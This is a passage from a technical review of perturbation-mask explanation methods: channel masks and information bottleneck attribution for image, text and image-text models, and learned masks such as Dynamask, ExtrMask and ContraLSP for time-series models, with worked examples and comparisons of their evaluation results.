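The correlation between masks from two trained networks is about the same as between masks from a trained network and a random one. The overlap is about three times as high for the two trained networks, but still low. The comparisons used different sets of images, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Two networks whose masks show low agreement can favour different sufficient regions and still recognize the class from either one. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels from the ViT-S/16 masks, filled in the rest from nearby pixels, and ran ConvNeXt-Tiny on the result. The average class probability was 54%, compared with 59% on ViT-S/16 itself and 44% on ConvNeXt-Tiny with randomly scattered pixels.

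### Choosing a representation

An outline suits a single compact object, such as a round lesion that a doctor may want to check or redraw, but it is a poor choice for blood vessels. On photographs of premature babies' retinas, SEAMS masks followed the twisting vessels and the border of the area without vessels, shapes that 13 numbers couldn't describe. Because a pixel-level mask is less restricted, it can also form adversarial patterns more easily, so it needs stricter checks.

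A coordinate network is most useful for studying how the evidence grows with area, if a few minutes per image is acceptable. Separate extremal searches are safer if the best region might jump from one place to another as the area changes.

Wavelets and shearlets are useful for finding out what kind of detail matters in one place, such as whether a classifier uses an animal's outline or the pattern of its fur. When the evidence is spread over several objects, extremal masks or SEAMS are useful because the user doesn't have to choose the number of outlines in advance.

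When the shape of the evidence is in doubt, it helps to run two methods that restrict the mask differently but use the same target and replacement. A thin region that appears in a SEAMS mask but not in an outline may be an artifact or real evidence that the outline can't represent. Comparing the effect of hiding that region with the effect of hiding a random one can help distinguish the two.

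## Adding noise or masks inside the network

A mask can also act on a network's hidden layers, where it shows which learned features a prediction depends on. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as fur or a curved edge, and each position in the grid records how strongly that pattern appears in one part of the image.

### Masks over channels

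Fong and colleagues adapted extremal perturbation to select channels instead of pixels. Let *h*(*x*) be the output of the chosen layer for image *x*, and *g* the rest of the network, up to the raw score of the target class. The mask *m* has one value per channel, which multiplies that channel at every position. The search maximizes

*g*(*m*·*h*(*x*)) − *w*·*R*ₐ(*m*)

where *R*ₐ is the sorted-mask penalty, *w* is its weight and *a* now counts channels. Removing a channel sets it to zero, the usual output of a detector whose pattern is absent. Channels have no natural order, so there are no neighbours to smooth over, and the number of channels is the only limit on the mask.

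They tested this on a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels of 14 by 14 positions. They ran 300 steps for each of 21 mask sizes. In one example, 25 channels (less than 5% of the layer) were enough to match the original raw score, but 20, the next smaller size they tried, were not.

A list of 25 channel numbers means little to a person, so Fong and colleagues used feature inversion to turn it into a picture. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image *I* to maximize

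Σ (*m*·*h*(*x*)) × *h*(*I*)

with the sum running over all channels and positions. They made one picture from all the channels and another from only the selected ones, and compared the two to see which parts of the photograph the selected channels encode. The pictures are synthetic, so they help people interpret the mask but don't test it. The test is the score that the network gives the masked features.

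Fong and colleagues also averaged the masks of all the validation images in each class to find the channel that the class relies on most. They show inversions of two such channels, and both look specific to their class.

### Mixing features with noise

A channel mask identifies the kind of feature the network needs, but not its location in the image. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which gives every position in every channel its own mask value. IBA replaces removed features with noise instead of zeros, which makes it possible to measure in bits how much information gets through.

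Let *R* be one hidden feature, and let *μ* and *σ* be its average and standard deviation over many images. IBA replaces *R* with

*Z* = λ*R* + (1 − λ)*ε*

where *ε* is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and standard deviation. Here λ is a mask value and not a penalty weight as in earlier sections. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains.

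The noise matches the feature's usual range because the later layers were trained on inputs in that range. The match is imperfect for partly removed features. At λ = 0.5, for example, *Z* typically has only half the variance of *R*, because averaging partly cancels independent fluctuations. The noise is also independent from one feature to the next, while real features vary together, so a layer full of noise is still off-manifold for the layers above.

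The idea comes from the information bottleneck principle, which looks for a representation that contains as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. For a single image, Schulz and colleagues minimize

−ln(probability of the target class) + β × (information cost)

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It replaces the information about the label, which is hard to compute. According to *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021), which applies IBA to chest x-ray models, the negative cross-entropy is a lower bound on that information.

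### The information cost of a feature

The cost measures how far the distribution of *Z* for this image is from pure noise. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, it equals

ln(*σ*₂/*σ*₁) + (*σ*₁² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²)/(2*σ*₂²) − ½

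The formula is simpler in standardized units. Let *r* = (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*, the number of standard deviations by which the feature differs from its average. In these units the noise has average 0 and standard deviation 1. *Z* has average λ*r*, because the mask shrinks the feature, and standard deviation 1 − λ, because only the noise is random. Substituting these values gives

cost = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²*r*² − 1]

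For λ = 0.5 and *r* = 2, the KL divergence is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 1 − 1) = 0.82 nats, or 0.82/0.693 = 1.18 bits. For *r* = 0, it is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 0 − 1) = 0.32 nats.

| λ | Cost in nats, *r* = 0 | Cost in nats, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 3.43 |
| 0.99 | 4.11 | 6.07 |

A feature whose value equals its average still has a penalty, because knowing that a feature is close to its average is informative. The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since a number without noise is infinitely precise.

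Schulz and colleagues' heatmap shows how much information passes through each location, although Sarpong and Commey describe the noise level there as the attribution. The amount of information also depends on *r*, so two features with the same noise level can have very different values on the map.

### Why the cost is an upper bound

The quantity of interest is the mutual information between *R* and *Z*, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the average over images of the KL divergence between *P*(*Z*|*R*), the distribution of *Z* for a given image, and *P*(*Z*), its distribution over all images. Nobody can compute *P*(*Z*) exactly, because that would require integrating over every possible set of hidden features, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with *Q*, the distribution of the noise.

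To see the effect, split the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

ln(*P*(*Z*|*R*)/*P*(*Z*)) = ln(*P*(*Z*|*R*)/*Q*(*Z*)) − ln(*P*(*Z*)/*Q*(*Z*))

Averaging both sides gives

mutual information = average cost − KL divergence of *P*(*Z*) from *Q*

The last term can't be negative, so the average estimate is never less than the mutual information. *Q* also treats all features as independent, which makes the estimate too high when they share information. For example, if two features always have the same value, adding their estimates counts much of the same information twice.

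The bound applies to the average over images, but a heatmap shows the value for one image. A value of 3 bits is therefore best read as an estimate.

### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues say that IBA guarantees that regions with zero bits are not necessary for the prediction. The argument doesn't depend on the bound, because a feature is assigned zero bits only if λ is 0, which replaces it with pure noise. If the network still predicts the class, that feature wasn't necessary.

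The guarantee holds only if the network still makes the same prediction with the noise added. When β is 100 times the recommended value, the search removes all the information and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. Every region then scores close to zero bits, although many were necessary, so a user should check the class probability with the noise in place. In practice the scores are also only close to zero, because the search never sets λ to exactly 0.

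A region with zero bits may still influence the original prediction because, as Schulz and colleagues point out, the network might use it when there is no noise. They also warn that the search, like preservation masks, may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class.

The guarantee is also limited to hidden features and does not cover pixels. In VGG-16, each position in the layer that Schulz and colleagues chose depends on a 60-by-60-pixel square, but the heatmap shows it as a square of about 8 by 8 pixels. The pixels under a zero-bit position can therefore still affect the prediction through neighbouring positions.

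### From hidden features to a heatmap

The per-image version of IBA works as follows:

1. Start with λ at about 0.993 for every feature, so that almost everything passes.
2. Make ten copies of the image's hidden features and add different noise to each.
3. Run the rest of the network, compute the loss and update the mask with Adam.
4. Repeat for ten steps in total, which means 100 runs of the network.
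5. Add up the costs of all the channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The search also blurs λ slightly at every step. Without the blur, the mask develops a grid pattern, because some layers skip part of their input. Blurring during the search also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions, so blurring only the finished heatmap would not have the same effect.

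For both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues chose a layer near the middle of the network, with 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels. A later layer has fewer positions, so the heatmap would be blurrier. An earlier layer would give finer detail, but the Gaussian assumption fits it less well.

The layer has *k* = 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 features, and the recommended β is 10/*k*, which makes the penalty ten times the average information let through per feature. Letting through another 0.01 nats per feature adds 0.1 to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only if it raises the class probability by more than about a tenth of its current value.

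The readout version trains a small second network to predict λ from the hidden features at several depths. Once trained on the whole ImageNet training set, it produces heatmaps without a new search for each image. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version because it performs better and needs only the average and variance of each feature.

### The 2020 experiments

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods. For the box test, they took 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the box around the object covered less than a third of the image. If the box contained *n* pixels, the score was the share of the *n* highest-rated pixels that fell inside it. For the degradation test, they replaced 8 by 8 pixel tiles with a constant value, once from most to least important and once from least to most important. The score was the area between the two curves of class probability.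 A higher score is better in both tests.

| | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the other methods | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| IBA, per image | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.582 |
| IBA, readout | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.490 |

The per-image version has a large lead on the box test and a small one on degradation, though with 14 by 14 tiles it came second on ResNet-50, at 0.571 against 0.577. The degradation comparison favours IBA because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that test but ran the other methods with their original settings. None of the ten other methods was a learned mask. IBA passed the weight-randomization check, as randomizing only the final layer lowered heatmap similarity by about 0.4.

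The search can also change the network's output substantially. ResNet-50 normally classifies 76.0% of the test images correctly. With a mask optimized for the correct class at β = 10/*k*, it classified 98.4% correctly, although the estimated information had fallen to about 4% of its starting value. Schulz and colleagues explain that the mask removes evidence against the correct class. For many images that ResNet-50 had misclassified, the heatmap therefore explains a prediction the network didn't originally make. Using the predicted class as the target would avoid this.

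### Bottlenecks at the input

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) object to two approximations in IBA. Enlarging a coarse grid only approximates the importance of pixels, and it makes sense only for networks whose hidden layers preserve the layout of the input. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer would give finer maps, but IBA's estimate of the information passing through the bottleneck becomes too high there, so the search removes too much. In their example photograph of a broom, the broom faded from the heatmap as they moved the bottleneck towards the first layer of VGG-16.

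Schulz and colleagues argued that treating features as independent is acceptable because it only overestimates the information. The broom example shows that overestimation can still change the explanation, since the search minimizes the overestimated information.

Zhang and colleagues' solution, InputIBA, has three stages. It first runs ordinary IBA on a middle layer. It then looks for a noisy version of the image that produces the same distribution of hidden features as the first stage did, using a second network trained to tell the two distributions apart. Finally, it learns a mask over the pixels, using this noisy image instead of pure noise as the reference distribution *Q*.

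Let *q* be the second stage's mask value for a pixel and λ the final one. With the standardized pixel value *r*, the cost becomes

ln((1 − *q*λ)/(1 − λ)) + [(1 − λ)² + *r*²λ²(1 − *q*)²]/(2(1 − *q*λ)²) − ½

When *q* = 0, this is the same as the IBA formula. When *q* = 0.9, the penalty for λ = 0.5 and *r* = 2 drops from 0.82 nats to 0.03. The final search therefore incurs almost no penalty for keeping the pixels that the second stage selected, but still incurs a large one for keeping other pixels. This prevents the object from fading, but it also means that the final mask largely reproduces the selections of the earlier stages.

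On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated each heatmap was inside the object's bounding box. InputIBA scored 0.476, extremal perturbation 0.421 and IBA 0.356. They also removed the pixels each method rated highest from a set of small images and retrained the network. Extremal perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA in this test, but smoothing InputIBA's heatmaps closed the gap.

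InputIBA takes 24 seconds per image on VGG-16. It still treats pixels as independent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for the dependence between pixels would give a better approximation.

### Bottlenecks in transformers

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT, a language model that splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. They put the bottleneck after the ninth of BERT's 12 layers and added up the information that passed through it for each token. The table shows how much the class probability fell when they removed the 11% of tokens that each method rated highest. LIME and integrated gradients are the general-purpose methods described earlier.

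| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI matched (logical relation between sentences) | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| RTE (a similar task) | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

IBA did best on three of these datasets but worst on AG News. Its results also varied by layer, and in a test on 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best ones. By layer 9, each token's representation also contains information from other tokens, so a high score shows that the network relies on the content at that position, but not that this content came from the word originally there.

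Choosing a layer is also difficult in vision transformers. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) show a photograph for which the second layer's heatmap marks a barrel, while those of the fifth and eighth layers mark the top and bottom of the wheels. They found that no layer gave the best insertion and deletion scores for most images. Combining the heatmaps of several layers improved the scores only for images that the network classified with high confidence.

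CoIBA puts a bottleneck in each of several layers and makes them all share one mask. The mask has a single value per image patch, applied to all channels, because the same-numbered channel may represent quite different things in different layers. A patch can score low only if the network can do without it in all of those layers. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, CoIBA scored 62.6% on insertion and 13.0% on deletion, compared with 59.1% and 17.2% for IBA.

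*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead builds the bottlenecks in from the start, training a vision transformer with limits on how much information its patches can exchange. This reveals which exchanges the new network needs, but it can't explain a network trained without the limits.

### Image–text models

CLIP is a model that converts images and captions into embeddings and gives matching pairs similar ones. It has no fixed set of classes, so IBA's cross-entropy term needs a substitute. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use the similarity between the two embeddings. To explain the image, their method, M2IB, adds noise inside the image encoder and maximizes

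average of cos(*e*, *g*(*Z*)) − β × (information cost)

where *e* is the caption's embedding and *g*(*Z*) the noisy image's. To explain the caption, it does the reverse.

Wang and colleagues multiplied each image in 2,000 image–caption pairs from the web by its heatmap and counted how often this made the image more similar to its caption. It did so for 41.6% of pairs with M2IB and 37.4% with the best alternative. On chest x-rays with boxes around the relevant findings, the overlap between heatmap and box was 22.6%, barely above the best alternative's 21.7%. M2IB took 1.2 seconds per pair, compared with 7.8 for RISE. M2IB is sensitive to its settings, and in photographs of a bridge and the sea it marked only part of the object. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP may rely on only a few patterns, but add that lowering β, one of these settings, enlarges the marked area.

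Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, also object that the random noise makes the heatmap vary from run to run and that the result depends on β. They add that the measured amounts of information are never negative, so the map can't show evidence against a match. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face although the caption is about a dog.

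Their alternative, NIB, removes the noise and multiplies the whole layer by a single number, which rises from 0 to 1 in ten steps. It computes the gradient of the similarity at each step, then scores each feature by multiplying its value by the average gradient. The scores can be negative and add up to the total change in similarity. NIB is essentially integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, with no mask to learn.

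On the web captions, the similarity increased for 42.5% of images with NIB and 39.3% with M2IB, and NIB was more than twice as fast. But NIB adds no noise, so it is no longer an information bottleneck in any useful sense. Multiplying a feature by 0.5 removes no information, because doubling the result recovers the original exactly. NIB therefore can't measure information in bits or provide the zero-bit guarantee.

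A bottleneck for CLIP produces a heatmap even when the caption doesn't match the image. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call such heatmaps "forced explanations". Their method learns a noise level for each image-caption pair. When the embeddings remain hard to match, the noise rises, which weakens the pressure to find matching features.

They measured the overlap between each heatmap and the object on a set of photographs with both accurate and deliberately altered captions.

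| Captions | NIB | M2IB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12.0% | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Altered | 7.1% | 8.7% | 11.8% |

TIB did best on both kinds of caption, so its advantage doesn't come only from handling mismatches. NIB did worse than M2IB here, although it had done better on the similarity test. All the scores are low, and a method can raise its overlap score by marking the object even when the caption is wrong. A test for forced explanations would pair photographs with completely unrelated captions and check whether the heatmaps stay almost empty. Huang and colleagues show examples in which TIB suppresses the heatmap for such pairs.

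## Masks for time series models

A mask for a time series has one value for every variable at every time step. For a hospital patient with 31 measurements an hour over 48 hours, the mask has 1,488 values, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph. The composite formula and the deletion and preservation objectives still apply, but plausible replacements for the masked data are harder to find.

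Time series models need their own masks partly because the order of inputs matters. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price has peaked. The model needs three prices in a row to detect a peak. A method that treats these prices as unrelated features loses the context their order provides.

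### A worked example

Suppose a patient has three measurements taken each hour for five hours, and a model's score is the rise in heart rate from hour 3 to hour 4, here 110 − 80 = 30. The replacement for each reading is the average of that reading and the ones just before and after it. At either end of the series, it is the average of the two available readings.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
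|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 74 | 80 | 80 | 110 | 116 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Composite | 77 | 78 | 80 | 110 | 113 |
| Temperature | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Composite | 37.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| Lactate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Composite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The composite still scores 30, so the two heart rates are sufficient. The half-kept lactate reading contributes nothing, and an area penalty would push its mask value to 0.

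The next table shows the score after removing the heart rates that matter, using four different replacements.

| Replacement | Hour 3 removed | Hour 4 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the hours before and after | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| Average with the hour before | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Average of the whole series (92) | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Zero | 110 | −80 | 0 |

Replacing the heart rate at hour 3 with zero creates a huge jump, so removing evidence raises the score to 110. Many datasets avoid such absurd values by rescaling each variable so that zero is the average over all patients. But zero is still informative, because it makes the patient look typical. Using the patient's own average instead can remove too little. If blood pressure has been low for two days, its average is low too, so the replacement removes almost nothing.

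Replacing readings with averages over nearby hours can also fail. Averaging each reading with the one before it makes hour 3 look irrelevant, because the readings at hours 2 and 3 happen to be equal. Averaging each reading with both its neighbours leaves a score of 12 even when both readings are removed, because the smoothed series still rises.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, adapts extremal perturbation to time series. It offers three perturbation operators, each of which uses only the variable's own history:

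- moving average: the composite formula, with each reading's replacement averaged from *W* steps before it to *W* steps after
- past average: the same formula, with the average covering only the current step and the *W* steps before it
- blur: the variable-width blur of the 2017 image method, applied over time

The past average suits forecasting, where future values are unknown. For a chosen area *a*, the preservation search minimizes

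prediction error + λ₁·*R*ₐ(*m*) + λ₂·Σ|*m*ₜ₊₁,ᵢ − *m*ₜ,ᵢ|

The prediction error compares the model's outputs on the composite and on the original series, using the squared difference for numerical predictions and the cross-entropy for classes. *R*ₐ is the sorted-mask penalty. The last term penalizes jumps in the mask between consecutive time steps, but not between variables, because their order in the table is arbitrary. In the example, the heart-rate mask (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) has a jump penalty of 2. Keeping hours 2 and 4 instead would raise it to 4.

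The search starts with every mask value at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 steps. As in extremal perturbation, the weight of the area penalty rises during the search, and finding the smallest sufficient area takes a separate search for each candidate area. Here the weight typically rises from 0.1 to 100. In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted 50 masks to every series.

### Mask information and entropy

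Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose two measures of a mask, which treat each mask value as the probability that a reading matters:

information = −Σ ln(1 − *m*)

entropy = −Σ[*m*·ln *m* + (1 − *m*)·ln(1 − *m*)]

One mask over ten readings has three values of 0.9 and seven of 0, and another has ten values of 0.5. Both contain about 6.9 units of information, but the first has an entropy of 0.98 and the second has an entropy of 6.93. The first mask is much easier to read because it clearly picks out three readings.

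These measures describe how decisive a mask is, not whether it picks out the right features. A mask of 1 everywhere has infinite information and zero entropy, even though it singles out no features. The measures also differ from the information term in IBA, which estimates how much of a feature's information remains after noise is added.

### Learning the replacement with ExtrMask

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that nearby values are often the wrong replacement for masked values. Suppose a series has a regular spike every ten steps and one unusually large spike at the end. A regular spike probably doesn't matter, but smoothing it away creates a gap that doesn't occur in the training data. A better replacement would be another regular spike, copied from further away in time.

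Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, learns the mask and simultaneously trains a second network, *g*, to produce the replacement *g*(*x*). This second network is a GRU, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. By default, it reads the series in both directions.

The new danger is that *g* can copy the input. If *g*(*x*) = *x*, an empty mask preserves the prediction perfectly and marks nothing as important. In the heart-rate example, *g* could keep the score at 30 without copying the readings, by outputting 0 at hour 3 and 30 at hour 4.

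ExtrMask discourages this by penalizing the size of the replacement. It minimizes

λ₁·Σ|*m*| + λ₂·Σ|*g*(*x*)| + prediction error

with both weights set to 1. Keeping a reading therefore adds 1 to the loss, while copying it through *g* adds its distance from zero. Copying is cheaper for any reading between −1 and 1, and in data rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, most readings are in that range. The penalty makes copying less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

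An experiment on synthetic data is consistent with this arithmetic. The relevant readings averaged about 1.5 in size, so at the default weights the penalty for copying them was larger than the penalty for keeping them, and the masks gave them an average value of 0.75. When Enguehard lowered λ₂ to 0.1, the penalty for copying became much smaller and the average mask value fell to 0.08. As with images, running the model on the replacement alone shows whether the replacement contains the answer.

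### Contrastive replacements in ContraLSP

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that blurred and learned replacements can both leak the label because they stay close to the original series. Zeros and averages avoid this but can produce off-manifold inputs. The paper's method, ContraLSP, trains the replacement network to make each series look more like series of a different kind.

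The network produces a replacement for every series in the dataset, and the method sorts these replacements into two clusters by similarity. Let *d*₁ be the average distance from one replacement to its nearest neighbours in its own cluster, and *d*₂ the average distance to randomly chosen members of the other. The loss includes

max(0, *d*₂ − *d*₁ − 1) + Σ|*g*(*x*)|

which pulls the replacement towards the other cluster. Liu and colleagues want *d*₂ to end up smaller than *d*₁, but the printed formula stops pulling once *d*₂ is no more than 1 larger.

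If the clusters match the classes, the replacement for a patient likely to die resembles a survivor's record. A preservation mask then has to keep enough evidence to outweigh evidence for the opposite prediction, which is a stricter requirement than when the replacement is neutral. But the clustering doesn't use labels, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may not be different enough.

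ContraLSP also uses sparse gates. Each mask value is

*m* = min(1, max(0, *μ* + noise))

where *μ* is a learned number. The area penalty adds up the probabilities that the gates are above 0, so it roughly counts open gates. A gate that is clearly open costs about the same at 0.7 as at 1, so the penalty puts little pressure on the values of readings that stay. A small network adjusts *μ* according to the trend in the series, which takes the place of a jump penalty.

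The contrastive part contributed little in Liu and colleagues' own test of the components. On a synthetic dataset called State, removing it lowered the precision score from 0.90 to 0.88, while removing the trend network lowered the score to 0.77.

### Tests with known relevant readings

In the State dataset, each series has three variables over 200 steps and switches between two hidden states. The label at each step depends on the second variable in one state and on the third in the other, so exactly a third of the readings are relevant. The model is a GRU trained to predict the labels.

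The usual scores are AUP and AUR. A reading counts as selected if its mask value is above a cut-off. AUP is the average precision (the share of selected readings that are relevant) over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and AUR is the average recall (the share of relevant readings that are selected) over the same cut-offs. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) repeated the test, and *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, reprints the results. The table gives AUP first and AUR second.

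| Tested by | Dynamask | ExtrMask | ContraLSP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88, 0.70 | – | – | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Enguehard | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.78 | – | 0.93, 0.44 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36, 0.79 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| Jang and colleagues | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.33 |

Dynamask's precision ranges from 0.34 to 0.88 on nominally the same test. Enguehard attributes part of the difference to errors in Dynamask's original code. In the last row, ExtrMask and ContraLSP produced almost empty masks. A leaking replacement or too strong an area penalty could cause this.

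AUR is also a poor measure of how well a method finds the relevant readings. A reading with a mask value of 0.7 counts as selected at 70% of the cut-offs, so AUR is the average mask value on the relevant readings. Methods that push mask values towards 1 therefore score higher, even if other methods rank the readings equally well.

This explains a result from another of Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests, in which a known function adds up the squares of 130 readings and ignores the rest. Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58 and integrated gradients only 0.14, although both had an AUP of 0.99. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients describes the function perfectly, giving each relevant reading exactly its square and every other reading 0. Its AUR is low because the test rescales the scores so that the largest is 1, and the average of 130 random squares is only about an eighth of the largest.

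Measures that depend only on the ranking avoid this problem. In the original test on State, Dynamask had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.85, and integrated gradients had 0.79. The gap in AUP was much larger (0.88 against 0.56).

The "correct" answer in State is also questionable. The network has to infer the hidden state to determine which variable sets the label, and both variables that can set the label help reveal that state. A network that has learned the task well therefore uses readings that the test counts as irrelevant. Jang and colleagues note more generally that a model may not rely on the readings that generated the data.

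### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The standard real-world test uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. A GRU uses 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Nobody knows which measurements the GRU relies on, so researchers replace the ones that each method ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes.

Liu and colleagues replaced the top 20%. The first two columns show how many predictions stayed the same, so lower is better. The last column shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, so higher is better.

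| | Unchanged, patient's average | Unchanged, zeros | Fall in probability, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 97.1% | −0.4 |
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 97.6% | 0.6 |
| ExtrMask | 98.2% | 94.3% | 10.8 |
| ContraLSP | 98.0% | 92.8% | 17.4 |

The newer masks clearly do better than the other methods when measurements are replaced with zeros, but the methods are within a percentage point of each other when the replacement is the patient's own average. Many measurements vary little over 48 hours, so replacing them with their average changes the prediction little.

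Learned replacements account for only a small part of ExtrMask's lead over Dynamask. Enguehard also ran ExtrMask with zeros in place of the replacement network. The table shows the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after replacing the top 20%. Higher values mean the predictions changed more.

| | Patient's average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| ExtrMask with zeros | 0.116 | 0.305 |
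| ExtrMask, default GRU | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| ExtrMask, GRU reading forwards only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

Most of the improvement came without any learned replacement. ExtrMask with zeros also has an advantage in the second column because the search and the test use the same replacement.

ExtrMask's masks suggested that the model relied mainly on the last few hours, and a direct test supported this. When Enguehard masked the final 12 hours, the model no longer predicted death for any of the patients it had previously classified as likely to die.

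### Do the usual tests favour masks?

Jang and colleagues argue that the MIMIC-III test is unfair because it replaces all the top readings at once. Suppose one method selects two readings that change the probability of death by +0.3 and −0.3, and another selects two that change it by +0.05 each. Replacing the first pair has no net effect, while replacing the second changes the probability by 0.1. The second method therefore scores higher on the test, even though each of its readings has a smaller effect.

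They showed this with integrated gradients, an old method that gives positive scores to readings that support the prediction and negative scores to those that oppose it. When they ranked readings by the size of the score and replaced the top 10%, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. Changing only the order, to rank by the signed score with supporting readings first, lowered the figure to 85.5%. This was the best result on the test, where lower is better, and well below ExtrMask's 93.0%.

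Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes readings one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

CPD = Σ|*F*(*x*ₖ) − *F*(*x*ₖ₊₁)|

Here *x*ₖ is the series without its *k* highest-ranked readings, and the sum also runs over the classes. In the example, the first pair now scores higher than the second. The table compares the two measures on MIMIC-III, with zeros replacing the removed readings.

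| | Unchanged after removing 20% (lower is better) | CPD, first 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| ExtrMask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

ContraLSP is the best of 14 methods on the first measure and the worst on the second. TIMING, Jang and colleagues' own method, is a version of integrated gradients that leaves random stretches of the series unchanged while it computes the gradients.

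The reversal is real, but CPD isn't neutral either. It requires ranking the readings, and a nearly on/off mask may give hundreds of them the same value, so the choice of the first 50 is partly arbitrary. CPD also counts every change in the prediction, including those caused by unfamiliar inputs. Jang and colleagues themselves warn that alternating between readings that support the prediction and readings that oppose it can inflate the score.

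A mask search looks for a set of readings with a large joint effect, and removing them together is a reasonable test of that effect. CPD is better for finding readings that matter individually, including those that count against the prediction. A doctor might want both kinds of information. Enguehard notes that ExtrMask can't distinguish supporting from opposing readings.

### Later tests and successors

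Later studies confirm that Dynamask's results depend heavily on the set-up. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measured how much predictions changed when it perturbed highly ranked readings. For one clinical model, Dynamask scored 0.034 when the readings were perturbed using neighbouring values and 0.252 when they were removed, the latter being the best result of any method. In *ShapeX* (2025), Dynamask's AUP on heart recordings was 0.72 for a convolutional network and 0.63 for a recurrent one. That difference may be legitimate, since two networks can use different parts of a heartbeat.

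*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found that removal tests often rated explanations as better for one class when comparison with the known relevant readings showed the opposite. The study used simple series with one variable and did not test learned masks, but its removal tests are of the same general kind as those used to evaluate them.

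One solution is to score explanations without replacing input values. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants the causes in synthetic forecasting data and compares each explanation with them. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates similar tests and includes ranking measures that don't depend on the scale of the scores. Both assume that the model uses the planted causes.

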